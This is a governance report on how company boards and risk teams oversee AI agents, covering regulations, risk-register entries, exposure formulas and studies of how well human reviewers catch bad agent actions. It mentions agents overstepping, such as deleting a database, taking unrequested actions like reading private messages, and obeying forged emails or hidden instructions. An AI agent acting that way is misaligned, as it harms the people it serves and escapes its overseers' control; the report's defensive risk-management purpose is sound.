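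The distinction between business risk and lawbreaking also appears in the second Boeing case. Larkin and colleagues explain that directors may use their judgment about business risks but have no discretion to disobey clear legal obligations. For the wholesaler's directors, knowingly accepting that an agent will sometimes pay the wrong supplier is a business decision. They would have a much weaker defence if they learned that an agent was sending customers' medical records to advertisers and let it continue.

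Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* argues that the duty to monitor central risks extends to AI that a business depends on. This seems plausible for a company that sells agents, or for an insurer whose agents settle most of its claims. It seems less plausible for a wholesaler with one payment agent, which must make payments but may not need the agent to do so.

These cases don't require a board to set a limit on unvalidated actions, but a limit could make a difference in court. If the board has set a maximum exposure of £100,000 and then receives a report showing £300,000, the need to act is hard to deny. In the second Boeing case, the detailed record helped the directors, so it would be poor reasoning for a board to avoid writing down a number because that seems safer. Directors are at risk if they set a limit, learn of a breach and do nothing.

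### What regulators ask of boards

Delaware's duty applies after something has gone wrong. Regulators ask boards for specific steps beforehand, with very different legal force.

| Rule or guidance | Who it covers | What it asks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms in the EU | The board sets the tolerance for technology risk and bears ultimate responsibility for managing it | Binding since 17 January 2025 |
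| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and food | The board approves security measures, oversees them and takes training | Binding through national laws, due by 17 October 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI systems | The company assigns competent people to oversee the system | Binding; most high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
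| UK Corporate Governance Code, Provision 29 | Companies with a main UK share listing | The board declares each year whether its material controls worked | Comply or explain, for financial years from 1 January 2026 |
| APRA's letter | Australian banks, insurers and pension funds | The board can challenge management on AI and oversees a strategy with triggers for action | Guidance, backed by binding standards |
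| Guidelines proposed by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) in November 2025 | Financial firms in Singapore | The board and senior management oversee AI risk and reflect it in risk appetite | Guidance that can affect how supervisors rate a firm |
| The Financial Stability Board's first sound practice | Financial firms worldwide | The board and senior management set boundaries for AI, which may include prohibited uses | Voluntary |

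DORA is the closest thing to a legal requirement for a board-level limit. A European bank's directors must set a tolerance for technology risk, and an agent with access to the bank's systems creates such a risk. But the regulation doesn't require a separate figure for agents, so a bank could comply by setting a general tolerance without translating it into limits on what an agent may do.

NIS2 covers many sectors outside finance, including food wholesale, so a European counterpart of the company in the example would probably fall under it if it had at least 50 employees. The company's directors would have to approve the security measures around the payment agent, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable for breaches. But the directive concerns the security of systems, so it may not apply when an agent pays the wrong supplier without having been hacked.

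Numerical limits are neither too minor nor too technical for directors to set. In Australia, APRA's binding standard on operational risk already requires boards to approve tolerance levels for disruptions to critical operations, including the longest acceptable outage and the most data the company could accept losing. Directors don't need to know how to restore a database to do this. In its letter on AI, APRA also expects "clearly defined triggers" for acting when AI does not work as expected, human involvement in high-risk decisions, and a credible fallback wherever AI supports critical operations. The letter isn't law, but APRA says it will take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement action where appropriate, against companies that fail to manage AI risks adequately.

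The MAS proposal is useful for deciding which agents deserve the board's attention. It would have firms assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Reliance includes how much the AI does without human involvement, which is close to the autonomy level.

### Prohibited uses and approval triggers

In its first sound practice, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggests that directors and senior managers set boundaries for an AI system by considering its autonomy, its effect on customers, the legal requirements and the firm's dependence on suppliers. It also suggests that they regularly review those boundaries, including past decisions not to use AI. A good ban is hard to write. The FSB's example of a prohibited use, fully automated decision-making in critical business areas, would cover a bank's fraud system that blocks suspicious card payments in a fraction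 of a second, yet few customers would want the bank to wait for a clerk. A ban on automating a specific action, such as closing a customer's account, works better than one that covers a whole area of the business.

The final version from October goes further on agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more closely. These triggers are the same as validation thresholds. The practices are still voluntary, but a supervisor can ask a bank why it ignored them.

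The Financial Stability Board also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents "do not reason like humans". This matters for any board that plans to apply its staff spending limits to agents. The wholesaler lets a clerk pay £10,000 alone partly because it expects the clerk to question an obvious error, such as an invoice for 4,000 kilos of saffron. An agent might question it too, or might pay because the invoice matches a purchase order. The clerk's limit is a reasonable starting point, but it relies on common sense that the company hasn't tested in the agent.

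### Human oversight in the EU AI Act and the UK code

The EU AI Act puts its human-oversight duties on companies, without singling out their boards. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU legislators agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

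Even then, the Act will rarely require human validation. The clearest case is when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk systems, the company can choose a weaker form of oversight if it suits the risk. An agent that only pays invoices would normally fall outside the high-risk category, so a board can't rely on the Act to set its limit.

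Under Provision 29 of the UK code, directors of a listed company must describe how they monitored its controls, declare whether the material ones were effective at the balance sheet date, and describe any that were not. Directors decide which controls are material, but they would struggle to justify leaving out a validation threshold if it is the main thing preventing an agent from emptying a bank account. If they include it, they need evidence that it worked, such as records of the bank refusing test payments above the limit. A company may depart from the provision, but it must publicly explain why.

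### California's law on autonomy as a defence

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents a company that gives an agent too much freedom from defending itself by blaming the agent. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both the laboratory that built a model and the wholesaler that connected it to a bank account.

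AB 316 is binding, but it doesn't make a company liable for everything its agent does. The person suing must still prove the case, and the company may still argue that its agent didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law concerns what a company owes to the people it harms, not directors' personal liability or the Caremark duty they owe to the company.

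The company is likely to bear the loss from an unvalidated action unless it has a better defence than that the agent acted independently. The main dispute will often be whether the loss was foreseeable, and the company's own records can count against it. If the wholesaler has recorded that its payment agent might obey a forged email, it can hardly tell a court that nobody foresaw this. Leaving the risk off the register would not help much, since the person suing can point to public incidents at other companies.

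## How is an agent risk written into the register?

A company can use an ordinary risk register for its AI agents, starting from a template such as the one in the IR 8286 reports from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the current base report, gives each risk an identifier, a priority, a description and a category. It then records the risk's likelihood, its impact and a rating that combines the two. The remaining fields cover the company's response and its cost, the risk's owner and the risk's status.

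A company can respond to a risk by accepting it, transferring part of it to an insurer, mitigating it with controls, or avoiding it by giving up the activity. One sample entry covers the theft of a PC from the reception area, with a likelihood of 0.75, an impact of 0.1 and a rating of 7.5%. The company accepts this risk and spends nothing. Another covers a natural disaster that cuts customers off. The company buys insurance for $125,000, and the entry is marked "closed".

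These fields suit assets that rarely change and risks that occur as single events, such as the theft of a PC. An agent can gain a new tool at any time and repeat the same mistake hundreds of times an hour. The table shows where the standard fields fall short and what a company can add.

| Standard field | Problem with an agent | Field to add |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The agent can do more as soon as someone gives it a new tool | Tools and permissions |
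| Likelihood | Past experience may not apply after a model update | Test coverage |
| Impact | One figure hides how fast the agent can repeat a mistake | Exposure and detection time |
| Impact | The loss depends on whether anyone can still undo the action | Reversibility window |
| Response | "Human oversight" could mean any of the five autonomy levels | Autonomy level |
| Owner | A department cannot switch off an agent at two in the morning | A named owner, with a deputy |
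| Status | A closed entry can become wrong without anyone touching it | Events that reopen the entry |

Quinn and colleagues let companies add fields, or keep the detail in a linked record so that the register stays short. For example, the entry can link to the agent's permissions in the agent inventory.

The entry on test coverage should also list what the company has not tested. "2,000 test refunds, no errors" is misleading if none of the tests included a forged email. NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025), a companion report, requires risk owners to have both the accountability and the authority to manage their risk, so the owner of an agent's risk must have the authority to stop the agent.

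The last field lists the events that trigger a review. The Financial Stability Board recommends assessing the risk of each use of AI when it begins and again afterwards, but this wording could allow the later assessment to wait until the next year.

### Why "AI risk: high" is useless

An entry that reads "AI risk: high" doesn't identify an event that might happen. Without one, nobody can estimate how often it will occur or what it would cost, tell whether a control has reduced the risk, or close the entry.

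Quinn and colleagues make the same complaint about a manager who says "I'm worried about floods". In their improved version, a hurricane causes a storm surge, which floods the data centre, damages critical file servers and costs the company revenue. With that detail, a risk manager can look up how often hurricanes reach that coast, price the servers and consider moving them upstairs.

An agent risk needs the same three parts. For a retailer whose agent issues refunds, they might be:

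- **Cause:** a model update changes how the agent reads the warehouse's return codes.
- **Event:** the agent refunds orders that customers never sent back.
- **Consequence:** the retailer pays out up to $240,000 before staff stop the agent.

Each part suggests a different control. The retailer could test model updates before they go live, have the payment system reject refunds without a warehouse scan, or check the refunds more often.

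The same event can have another cause, such as a thief hiding an instruction in a message to customer service to trick the agent into paying. This cause deserves a separate entry because it calls for different controls and probably a different owner, such as the CISO. Causes with the same owner and controls need only one entry.

Registers also accumulate entries that aren't risks. NIST advises risk managers to talk to the register's owner and then remove threats, vulnerabilities and audit findings listed as risks. For example, "The refund agent's logs are incomplete" is a weakness that belongs in the entry for wrong refunds, because it lengthens the detection time.

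Recent news can also distort the list. Quinn and colleagues warn of availability bias, the tendency to focus on threats that come easily to mind. After reading about the Replit database deletion, a company might write five entries about deletion and none about an agent that applies the wrong discount. They also recommend looking at what has already happened to similar organisations, so the remedy is to read about a wide range of failures, including mundane ones.

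### How much could a refund agent lose?

The word "exposure" has two meanings here. Quinn and colleagues use it for likelihood combined with impact, which is why the stolen PC has an exposure of 7.5%. For an agent, exposure means the largest loss the agent could cause before someone stops it, however unlikely that loss is. A company that records both measures in its register should give the columns different names.

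In an invented example, a retailer's agent can issue up to 400 refunds an hour, and the payment provider rejects any refund above $200. If the agent starts issuing incorrect refunds, staff notice and stop it within three hours.

Exposure = cap per refund × refunds per hour × detection time in hours

Exposure = $200 × 400 × 3 = $240,000

If this happens once every two years, the expected loss is at most $120,000 a year. This is an upper limit because many of the wrong refunds would be for less than $200, and staff might notice after 40 minutes.

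The result is a true maximum only if each of the three numbers is also a maximum. The $200 cap meets this test because the payment provider enforces it. The hourly rate has to be the fastest the agent can go, not its average. Detection time has to cover the worst case, including the minutes between spotting the problem and stopping the agent. If nobody watches the refunds overnight, three hours could easily become twelve, and the exposure would be $960,000.

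An average of $120,000 a year can also mislead, because no single year will cost that amount. If the incidents are independent, a given year has about a 61% chance of having none and about a 9% chance of having two or more. The retailer must be able to afford the bad years. Quinn and colleagues illustrate a fuller method, which plots the chance of losing more than any given sum. In their example, an imaginary organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

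The formula covers only the refunds. Staff will spend days writing to customers, and some customers will stop shopping there. Quinn and colleagues call these secondary losses and warn that leaving them out makes the total too low.

The formula also fits only damage that builds up over time. An agent that can delete the customer database can destroy all of it with one command, so the exposure is the whole database, however quickly someone notices. The same applies to an agent that can publish a confidential file.

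### The complete entry

Here is the whole entry for the invented retailer, whose board has set a tolerance of $250,000 for any one incident. All figures describe residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the agent's current controls in place.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and category | CS-07, payment errors |
| Priority | 2 |
| Description | A model update changes how the refund agent reads return codes. It refunds orders that customers never returned, and the retailer loses the money. |
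| Autonomy level | Level 3 up to $200. Level 1 above $200, where an employee approves and issues each refund. |
| Tools and permissions | Reads orders and returns; writes a status and a reason on each order; issues refunds up to $200. Cannot change card details. |
| Likelihood | Once every two years. An estimate by customer service and the risk team, with no incidents yet to base it on. |
| Exposure | $240,000 ($200 × 400 an hour × 3 hours) |
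| Expected loss | At most $120,000 a year, before secondary losses |
| Detection time | Three hours. A clerk compares refunds with warehouse scans every two hours and needs up to an hour to confirm a problem and stop the agent. The agent runs only during the clerk's shift. |
| Reversibility window | Until midnight, when the payment provider sends the day's refunds to the banks |
| Test coverage | 2,000 test refunds with the live tools and limits, no errors. Not tested: forged messages, damaged return codes. |
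| Response | Mitigate, through the cap, the clerk's checks and the limited shift |
| Response cost | $45,000 a year, mostly the clerk's time |
| Owner | Joan Becker, head of customer service. Deputy: Tom Hale. Both can switch the agent off. |
| Status | Open. Exposure is within the board's tolerance. |
| Events that reopen the entry | A model update, a new tool, a higher cap or rate, a change to the clerk's checks, or any wrong refund above $1,000 in total |

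A reader who doubts the likelihood can still rely on the exposure, because it comes from limits that someone can test. The likelihood of once every two years is little better than a guess, and is described that way in the entry. The 2,000 clean tests do little to improve it. They suggest that an ordinary refund goes wrong less than about 0.15% of the time, but they don't measure how often a model update will make every refund go wrong at once.

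The midnight deadline could save the retailer a lot of money if the clerk finds the problem at 7 p.m. and cancels everything. But it doesn't reduce the exposure, because the provider's cancellation page might be down that evening.

### The inventory lists agents, the register lists risks

The refund agent has one row in the agent inventory but might appear in three register entries, one each for wrong refunds, stolen credentials and leaked customer data.

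Software can collect many of the facts in the inventory. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose scanning the agents' configuration files whenever someone changes them, and recording each agent's model version, its tools, the other systems it depends on and a digital fingerprint of its instructions. People have to make the judgements in the register about what could go wrong and what to do about it.

Comparing the agent inventory with the risk register shows which agents have risks that nobody has considered and which entries are no longer needed because the agent no longer exists. When the inventory shows a new model version, the system can notify the owner of every entry linked to that agent, but only if the entry contains the agent's identifier.

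### Finding the risks step by step

An owner who starts with a blank page will probably miss something. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, offer a method for finding risks, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. Two of the three work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They classify an agent by what it can do, such as make payments or run code, because dozens of different tools may give it the same ability. For the refund agent, the steps would go like this:

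1. **Describe the system.** List its components (the model, tools, instructions and memory), its design (how agents connect, who may access what, and how people monitor it) and its capabilities. The framework has 13 capabilities to choose from. The refund agent's most important one is "business transactions".
2. **Ask how each part could fail.** The agent may fail by itself, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. Each failure should lead to a specific kind of harm, such as a data breach or a false statement to customers.
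3. **Score the risks.** The framework includes a draft list of risks, each tied to a component, design feature or capability. The company picks those that apply and scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood.
4. **Apply the relevance threshold.** The company sets a minimum score for impact and another for likelihood. Only risks that reach both minimums go on to the next step.
5. **Choose controls.** For payments, the draft suggests asking for confirmation before each transaction, or letting the agent only propose payments that a separate system carries out.
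6. **Judge what remains.** If the residual risk is too high, the company adds controls.

Khoo and colleagues apply this to two imaginary agents. The first searches the web and writes research reports. It starts with 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the threshold, and those 10 call for 17 controls. The second builds simple web applications for people who can't program. It starts with 48 risks and keeps 25, partly because its owner set a lower minimum for likelihood. (The draft list has only 46 risks, so the examples seem to come from a different version.)

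The framework is a good source of ideas, and a department can use it without a security specialist. But its standard wording for payment risks, "unauthorised execution of business transactions", would be only slightly better as a register entry than "AI risk: high". The owner still has to turn it into a cause, an event and a consequence.

The relevance threshold is the weakest step. For the research agent, a risk must score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood to stay in the register. This excludes a catastrophic risk that scores 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, but keeps a moderate one that scores 3 and 4. The refund entry could easily be excluded too, since few people would give a 4 for likelihood to something that happens every two years. A company can fix this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood score.

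The likelihood scores may not measure frequency. Khoo and colleagues give database deletion by the application builder a 4 out of 5, citing the Replit case, yet describe such failures as relatively rare. The score seems to reflect that such a deletion has happened somewhere, which is useful to know, but nobody can multiply it by the cost of a deletion to get an expected loss.

The framework advises companies to keep only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps speculation out, but a company that follows the advice will tend to add a new kind of failure only after somebody else has suffered it. The draft also grades controls from 0, for essential, to 2, for best practice in high-risk systems. Human approval of high-impact actions appears at both level 0 and level 1, so the company has to decide whether to make it compulsory. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they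 have not yet evaluated the framework empirically.

### A materiality score for each agent

Khoo and colleagues sort the risks of one agent. A company with 200 agents also has to decide which of them to examine first, and for this Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a materiality score:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the agent's potential impact, from 1 to 10. A is its autonomy level, from 1 to 5. T is the total points for its tools. Each tool adds 0.5 points if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads outside data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes. T cannot exceed 20, so the highest possible score is 38.

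Agents with at least 28.5 points go into tier 1, those with at least 15.2 into tier 2 and the rest into tier 3. The tier determines how thoroughly the company tests the agent. Tier 1 requires simulated attacks, tests at the limits of each tool and at least 500 recorded samples of the agent's reasoning. Tier 3 requires only checks on the distribution of the agent's outputs.

Suppose the retailer gives its refund agent an impact of 7, and the agent works at level 3 for most refunds. The agent has two tools that read internal data, one that makes reversible changes to orders and one that pays refunds, which the retailer counts as irreversible. T is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 8.5. The score is 0.6 × (7 × 3) + 0.4 × 8.5 = 16.0, which puts the agent in tier 2.

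The head of customer service might object that the refund tool is reversible because staff can cancel refunds until midnight. T would then fall to 6 and the score to 15.0, which is tier 3. Rating the impact 6 instead of 7 would have the same effect. Either change is reasonable and would exempt the agent from the tougher tests.

### What do combined scores hide?

Autonomy levels are ordinal, so they rank agents without showing how far apart they are. Level 4 involves less supervision than level 2, but not necessarily half as much. Multiplying the levels treats the gaps between them as measured quantities.

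How the levels are numbered can change which agent ranks first. For example, two agents might have the same tools, but the first has an impact of 9 and works at level 2, while the second has an impact of 4 and works at level 5. I × A is 18 for the first and 20 for the second, so the second ranks higher. If the five levels are numbered 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 instead, their order is the same, but the first agent scores 27 and the second 24. The first now ranks higher, although neither agent has changed.

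Very different agents can also get the same score, even when they need different controls. An agent with an impact of 8 at level 2 scores 16, and so does one with an impact of 4 at level 4. The first could do serious harm, but people have a chance to block each action, so it needs a reliable person watching. The second does modest harm that nobody sees unless a rule flags it, so it needs better rules.

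The formula also puts every level 1 agent in tier 3. Even with an impact of 10 and the maximum for tools, such an agent scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. An agent that proposes large trades, each approved by an employee, would therefore get only the lightest tests, which is dangerous unless the employee catches the bad trades.

Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool score because a harmless agent that reads 60 internal data sources would otherwise rank near the top. But four tools that make irreversible changes also reach the cap, so a fifth adds nothing to the score, and forty read-only tools count for as much as those four.

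The score also doesn't account for speed or detection time. If the retailer slowed its refund agent from 400 refunds an hour to 40, the exposure would fall from $240,000 to $24,000, but the score would stay at 16.0 unless someone lowered the impact rating.

The materiality score is still a quick way to decide which of 200 agents to look at first, and a consistent rule is better than letting each department judge its own agents. It shouldn't be used to decide whether a risk is within the board's tolerance, because nobody can convert 16 points into a sum of money. Quinn and colleagues' sample register has a milder form of the same problem, since an impact of 0.1 isn't a fraction of any defined quantity. They prefer numerical methods where the data allow it, and encourage companies to express risks in money.

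### From hundreds of entries to the few the board sees

The board can't read an entry for every agent. NIST's companion report describes how a company reduces many registers to a short list. The risk team first collects all the entries in one place and gives each an identifier that shows its source, such as A-1 for the first risk from system A. It then converts them to the same columns and scales, merges duplicates, drops minor risks and settles disagreements. The result is an enterprise risk register, and its most important entries form a shorter enterprise risk profile. Quinn and colleagues mention a top-ten list as one possible form.

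The retailer might start with 65 entries about agents and combine 14 of them, including the refund entry, into one line for the board: "Agents pay out money wrongly; largest exposure from one incident $240,000; within tolerance." A director who wants to know more can follow the identifiers back to the refund agent and its owner. NIST insists that managers should still be able to see the original entries.

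When a department's register lacks a column, NIST suggests filling it with a default value such as "N/A" or "0". If the missing value is the detection time for an agent's errors, a zero would mean that staff notice every problem instantly, and the calculated exposure would also be zero. A missing value should be entered as "unknown", and the entry should stay at the top of the list until someone fills it in.

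Merging entries can also hide a large loss. One NIST method combines several estimates by taking the lowest as the best case, the highest as the worst and the average of the rest as the most likely. This works when several people have estimated the same risk. But if the retailer runs separate refund agents in three countries, with exposures of $240,000, $90,000 and $60,000, the method would give a worst case of $240,000. If all three agents use the same model, one bad update could cost $390,000, well above the board's tolerance.

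Dropping minor risks has the same drawback, so the risk team should look for shared models, accounts and suppliers before it removes anything.

Quinn and colleagues suggest recording linked risks together. A company with separate entries for a website outage and a customer help desk outage may need a third for both happening at once. The retailer could likewise add an entry for a faulty update to the model that all its refund agents share. Someone with authority over all three countries would own that entry, and it is probably the one the board should see.

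### When another system uses the agent's output

A complete entry can become wrong even if the agent doesn't change. Suppose the marketing department sets up a program to win back disappointed customers. It reads the reason the refund agent writes on each order and sends a $50 voucher to everyone who got a refund for a faulty product. No employee checks the vouchers before they go out. The program follows one fixed rule and isn't an AI agent, so nobody adds it to the agent inventory.

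A few months later, a model update causes the refund agent to pay for orders that customers never returned and to mark them all as faulty. The clerk stops the agent after three hours and 1,200 refunds. The refunds cost up to $240,000, as estimated in the register. The vouchers cost another $60,000, bringing the total to $300,000, above the board's tolerance of $250,000.

Nobody broke a rule when marketing connected the voucher program. The refund agent still had the same model, tools, cap and rate, so none of the events that reopen its entry had occurred, and Joan Becker had no reason to look at it again. Marketing saw a program that sends out small vouchers and had no reason to think about refunds. The clerk compares refunds with warehouse scans and would never see a voucher. Even if staff cancel the refunds before midnight, the customers still have their vouchers.

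The materiality score would not have reflected this either, because it depends only on the agent's own impact, autonomy and tools. It would stay at 16.0 if ten more systems began to rely on the agent's records, unless someone raised the impact rating.

Narayanan and Nagaraj do address such links in another part of their framework, where they draw the inventory as a map with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. When an agent fails a test, it stops, and so does every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In their simulation, the failure of an agent that executes trades blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running.

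But the map includes only the links that someone has declared, and marketing did not know it had to declare anything. The retailer would do better to control access to the refund records. If every new program needs Becker's permission to read them, she learns about the voucher program before it sends its first voucher. She can then add $60,000 to the exposure, see that the total exceeds the tolerance, and ask marketing to limit the number of vouchers per hour. The entry should also be reopened when another system starts to use what the agent writes.

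## Does human validation catch bad actions?

The retailer's refund agent needs an employee's approval for any refund above $200. This takes up the employee's time. It always produces a record of who approved each refund, but whether it stops a bad refund depends on how well the employee reviews the request. In three recent experiments, people stopped between 14% and 60% of the bad actions or errors they had a chance to catch.

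### Experiments on reviewers

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask users for approval before running most commands, and Anthropic wanted to compare their decisions with an automated check by an AI model. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

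Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Someone guarding an employer's live database would probably take more care, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how a company's own staff would perform.

People did better in a smaller study of everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to review every action approved 96 of the 238 unrequested ones (40%). They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions,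 about eight seconds each.

Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. But 12 also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. As in Anthropic's study, nobody stood to lose anything real.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed, and the instructions warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's stated confidence is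 therefore weak evidence that the reviewer is right.

Success also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. How many bad actions a reviewer catches depends heavily on the kind of error, so a company can't assume that a figure from one of these studies applies to its own reviewers.

### How often do people approve requests?

Records of real use show how often people approve an agent's requests, but not how often they should have refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company later reported 97%. These rates don't show whether users are careless. If 3% of requests are bad and users refuse 3%, they could be refusing all of the bad requests or none of them.

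A better sign of inattention is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. People evidently do object when a request concerns something they care about. But they may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that they approve dangerous commands without checking them.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users choose the mode and may choose differently for risky jobs, so differences in the work could explain some of this gap.

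The settings that users choose are more worrying for a board. By June 2026, 62% of users had either switched off permission requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that can run almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. A board that requires human validation should therefore ask whether staff can turn it off. In Claude Code, an administrator can lock the setting for the whole organisation.

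### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Researchers often explain poor reviewing by automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, or by approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention after answering many requests in a row. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes both as obstacles to overseeing agents. Companies that sell an alternative to approving every request also cite fatigue. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

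Fatigue and automation bias call for different remedies. If fatigue is the main problem, reviewers will start well and get worse, and sending them fewer requests should fix most of the problem. If automation bias is the main problem, they will miss bad actions from the first request onwards. Sending fewer requests won't help much then, but requiring reviewers to reach their own view before they see the agent's might help.

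Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with fatigue. But they missed about 83% even early in a session, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures. Automation bias, indifference or not understanding the command might explain the rest.

Yan's results also suggest that sending people fewer approval requests is not enough. One group of participants chose in advance whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action. They received about 11 requests each instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the unrequested actions they had to decide on, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel protected. The comparison is imperfect because the people who set rules saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about,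 and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended.

Seeing an agent fail can make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the agent had obviously failed on the task just before. When one trouble-free task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they give companies reason to doubt that a past incident will keep reviewers alert.

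Reviewers may also lose the skill to review. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its human operators get, although they still have to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents have the same effect, though there is still little evidence on agents specifically. At the retailer, clerks learn what a suspicious return looks like by processing returns by hand, which a clerk who joined after the agent may never have done. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their skills, which for the retailer could mean having each clerk process some returns by hand every week.

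### Why a validated action is not a safe one

If reviewers catch a share *c* of bad actions, the remaining share, 1 − *c*, still takes effect:

Bad actions that take effect = bad actions proposed × (1 − *c*)

If the refund agent proposes 50 wrong refunds above $200 in a month, an employee who catches 60% of them still lets 20 through. An employee who catches them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers would let 43 through.

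A second reviewer helps less than it seems, because both reviewers look at the same screen and each may count on the other to read it properly. If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers who each catch 60% of bad actions would together catch 84%.

Human approval makes a loss less likely but doesn't reduce the largest possible loss. The $240,000 exposure in the retailer's register covers only the refunds up to $200 that the agent issues alone. Suppose the faulty model update also makes the agent send the employee 15 wrong refunds an hour for approval, averaging $800 each. Exposure is a maximum, so the calculation has to assume that the employee approves them all. Over three hours, they would add $36,000 and bring the total to $276,000, above the board's tolerance of $250,000. Even if the employee caught 60% of them, the total would be $254,400, and a retailer that treated approved refunds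 as safe wouldn't know it had exceeded its tolerance.

### How many reviewers would it take?

The retailer could also ask employees to approve the small refunds. The agent can issue 400 an hour. At three minutes each, reviewing an hour's refunds would take 20 hours, so the retailer would need 20 reviewers working without breaks. If each costs $40,000 a year, the team would cost $800,000 a year, more than six times the expected loss from wrong refunds, which is at most $120,000 a year.

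A manager under pressure might instead give all 400 refunds to one person, and the company could still tell its board that an employee approves every refund. That person would have nine seconds for each one, about the pace at which Yan's participants let through 40% of the unrequested actions.

Checking only the largest 5% of refunds leaves 20 an hour, which one reviewer can handle at three minutes each. This works well when a few actions account for most of the money, as with payments to suppliers, but badly for this agent, whose refunds are all capped at $200. In the worst case, the agent pays out $80,000 in an hour and the reviewer checks only $4,000 of it. The reviewer might still notice a problem and stop the agent, but the review would then serve to detect problems, which a random sample might do just as well.

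### What do experts recommend?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used in public decisions. Green concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected of them, so the policies gave false reassurance and made it easier for agencies and suppliers to adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the harm. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Under the same rule, a company's managers would have to show the board that human validation works before they adopt an AI agent that relies on it.

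The Financial Stability Board takes a milder view in its tenth sound practice, which asks financial institutions for "appropriate and effective human oversight". The consultation version from June calls oversight meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It recommends that firms:

- reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions;
- record when people override the AI, and look for patterns;
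- check whether reviewers are effective, and investigate those who always approve or who constantly override;
- give the monitoring of a system after launch to staff who did not design it.

The Financial Stability Board does not expect people to approve every AI decision. It suggests that this may suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. As firms use AI more widely, they may need what it calls "AI-in-the-loop", where AI raises alerts and people respond. It accepts that some monitoring may have to be continuous or performed by AI, but holds that the institution and its people remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets this as a response to the limits of human review at scale. This is fair, although the Board's consultation report doesn't estimate how much one person can review.

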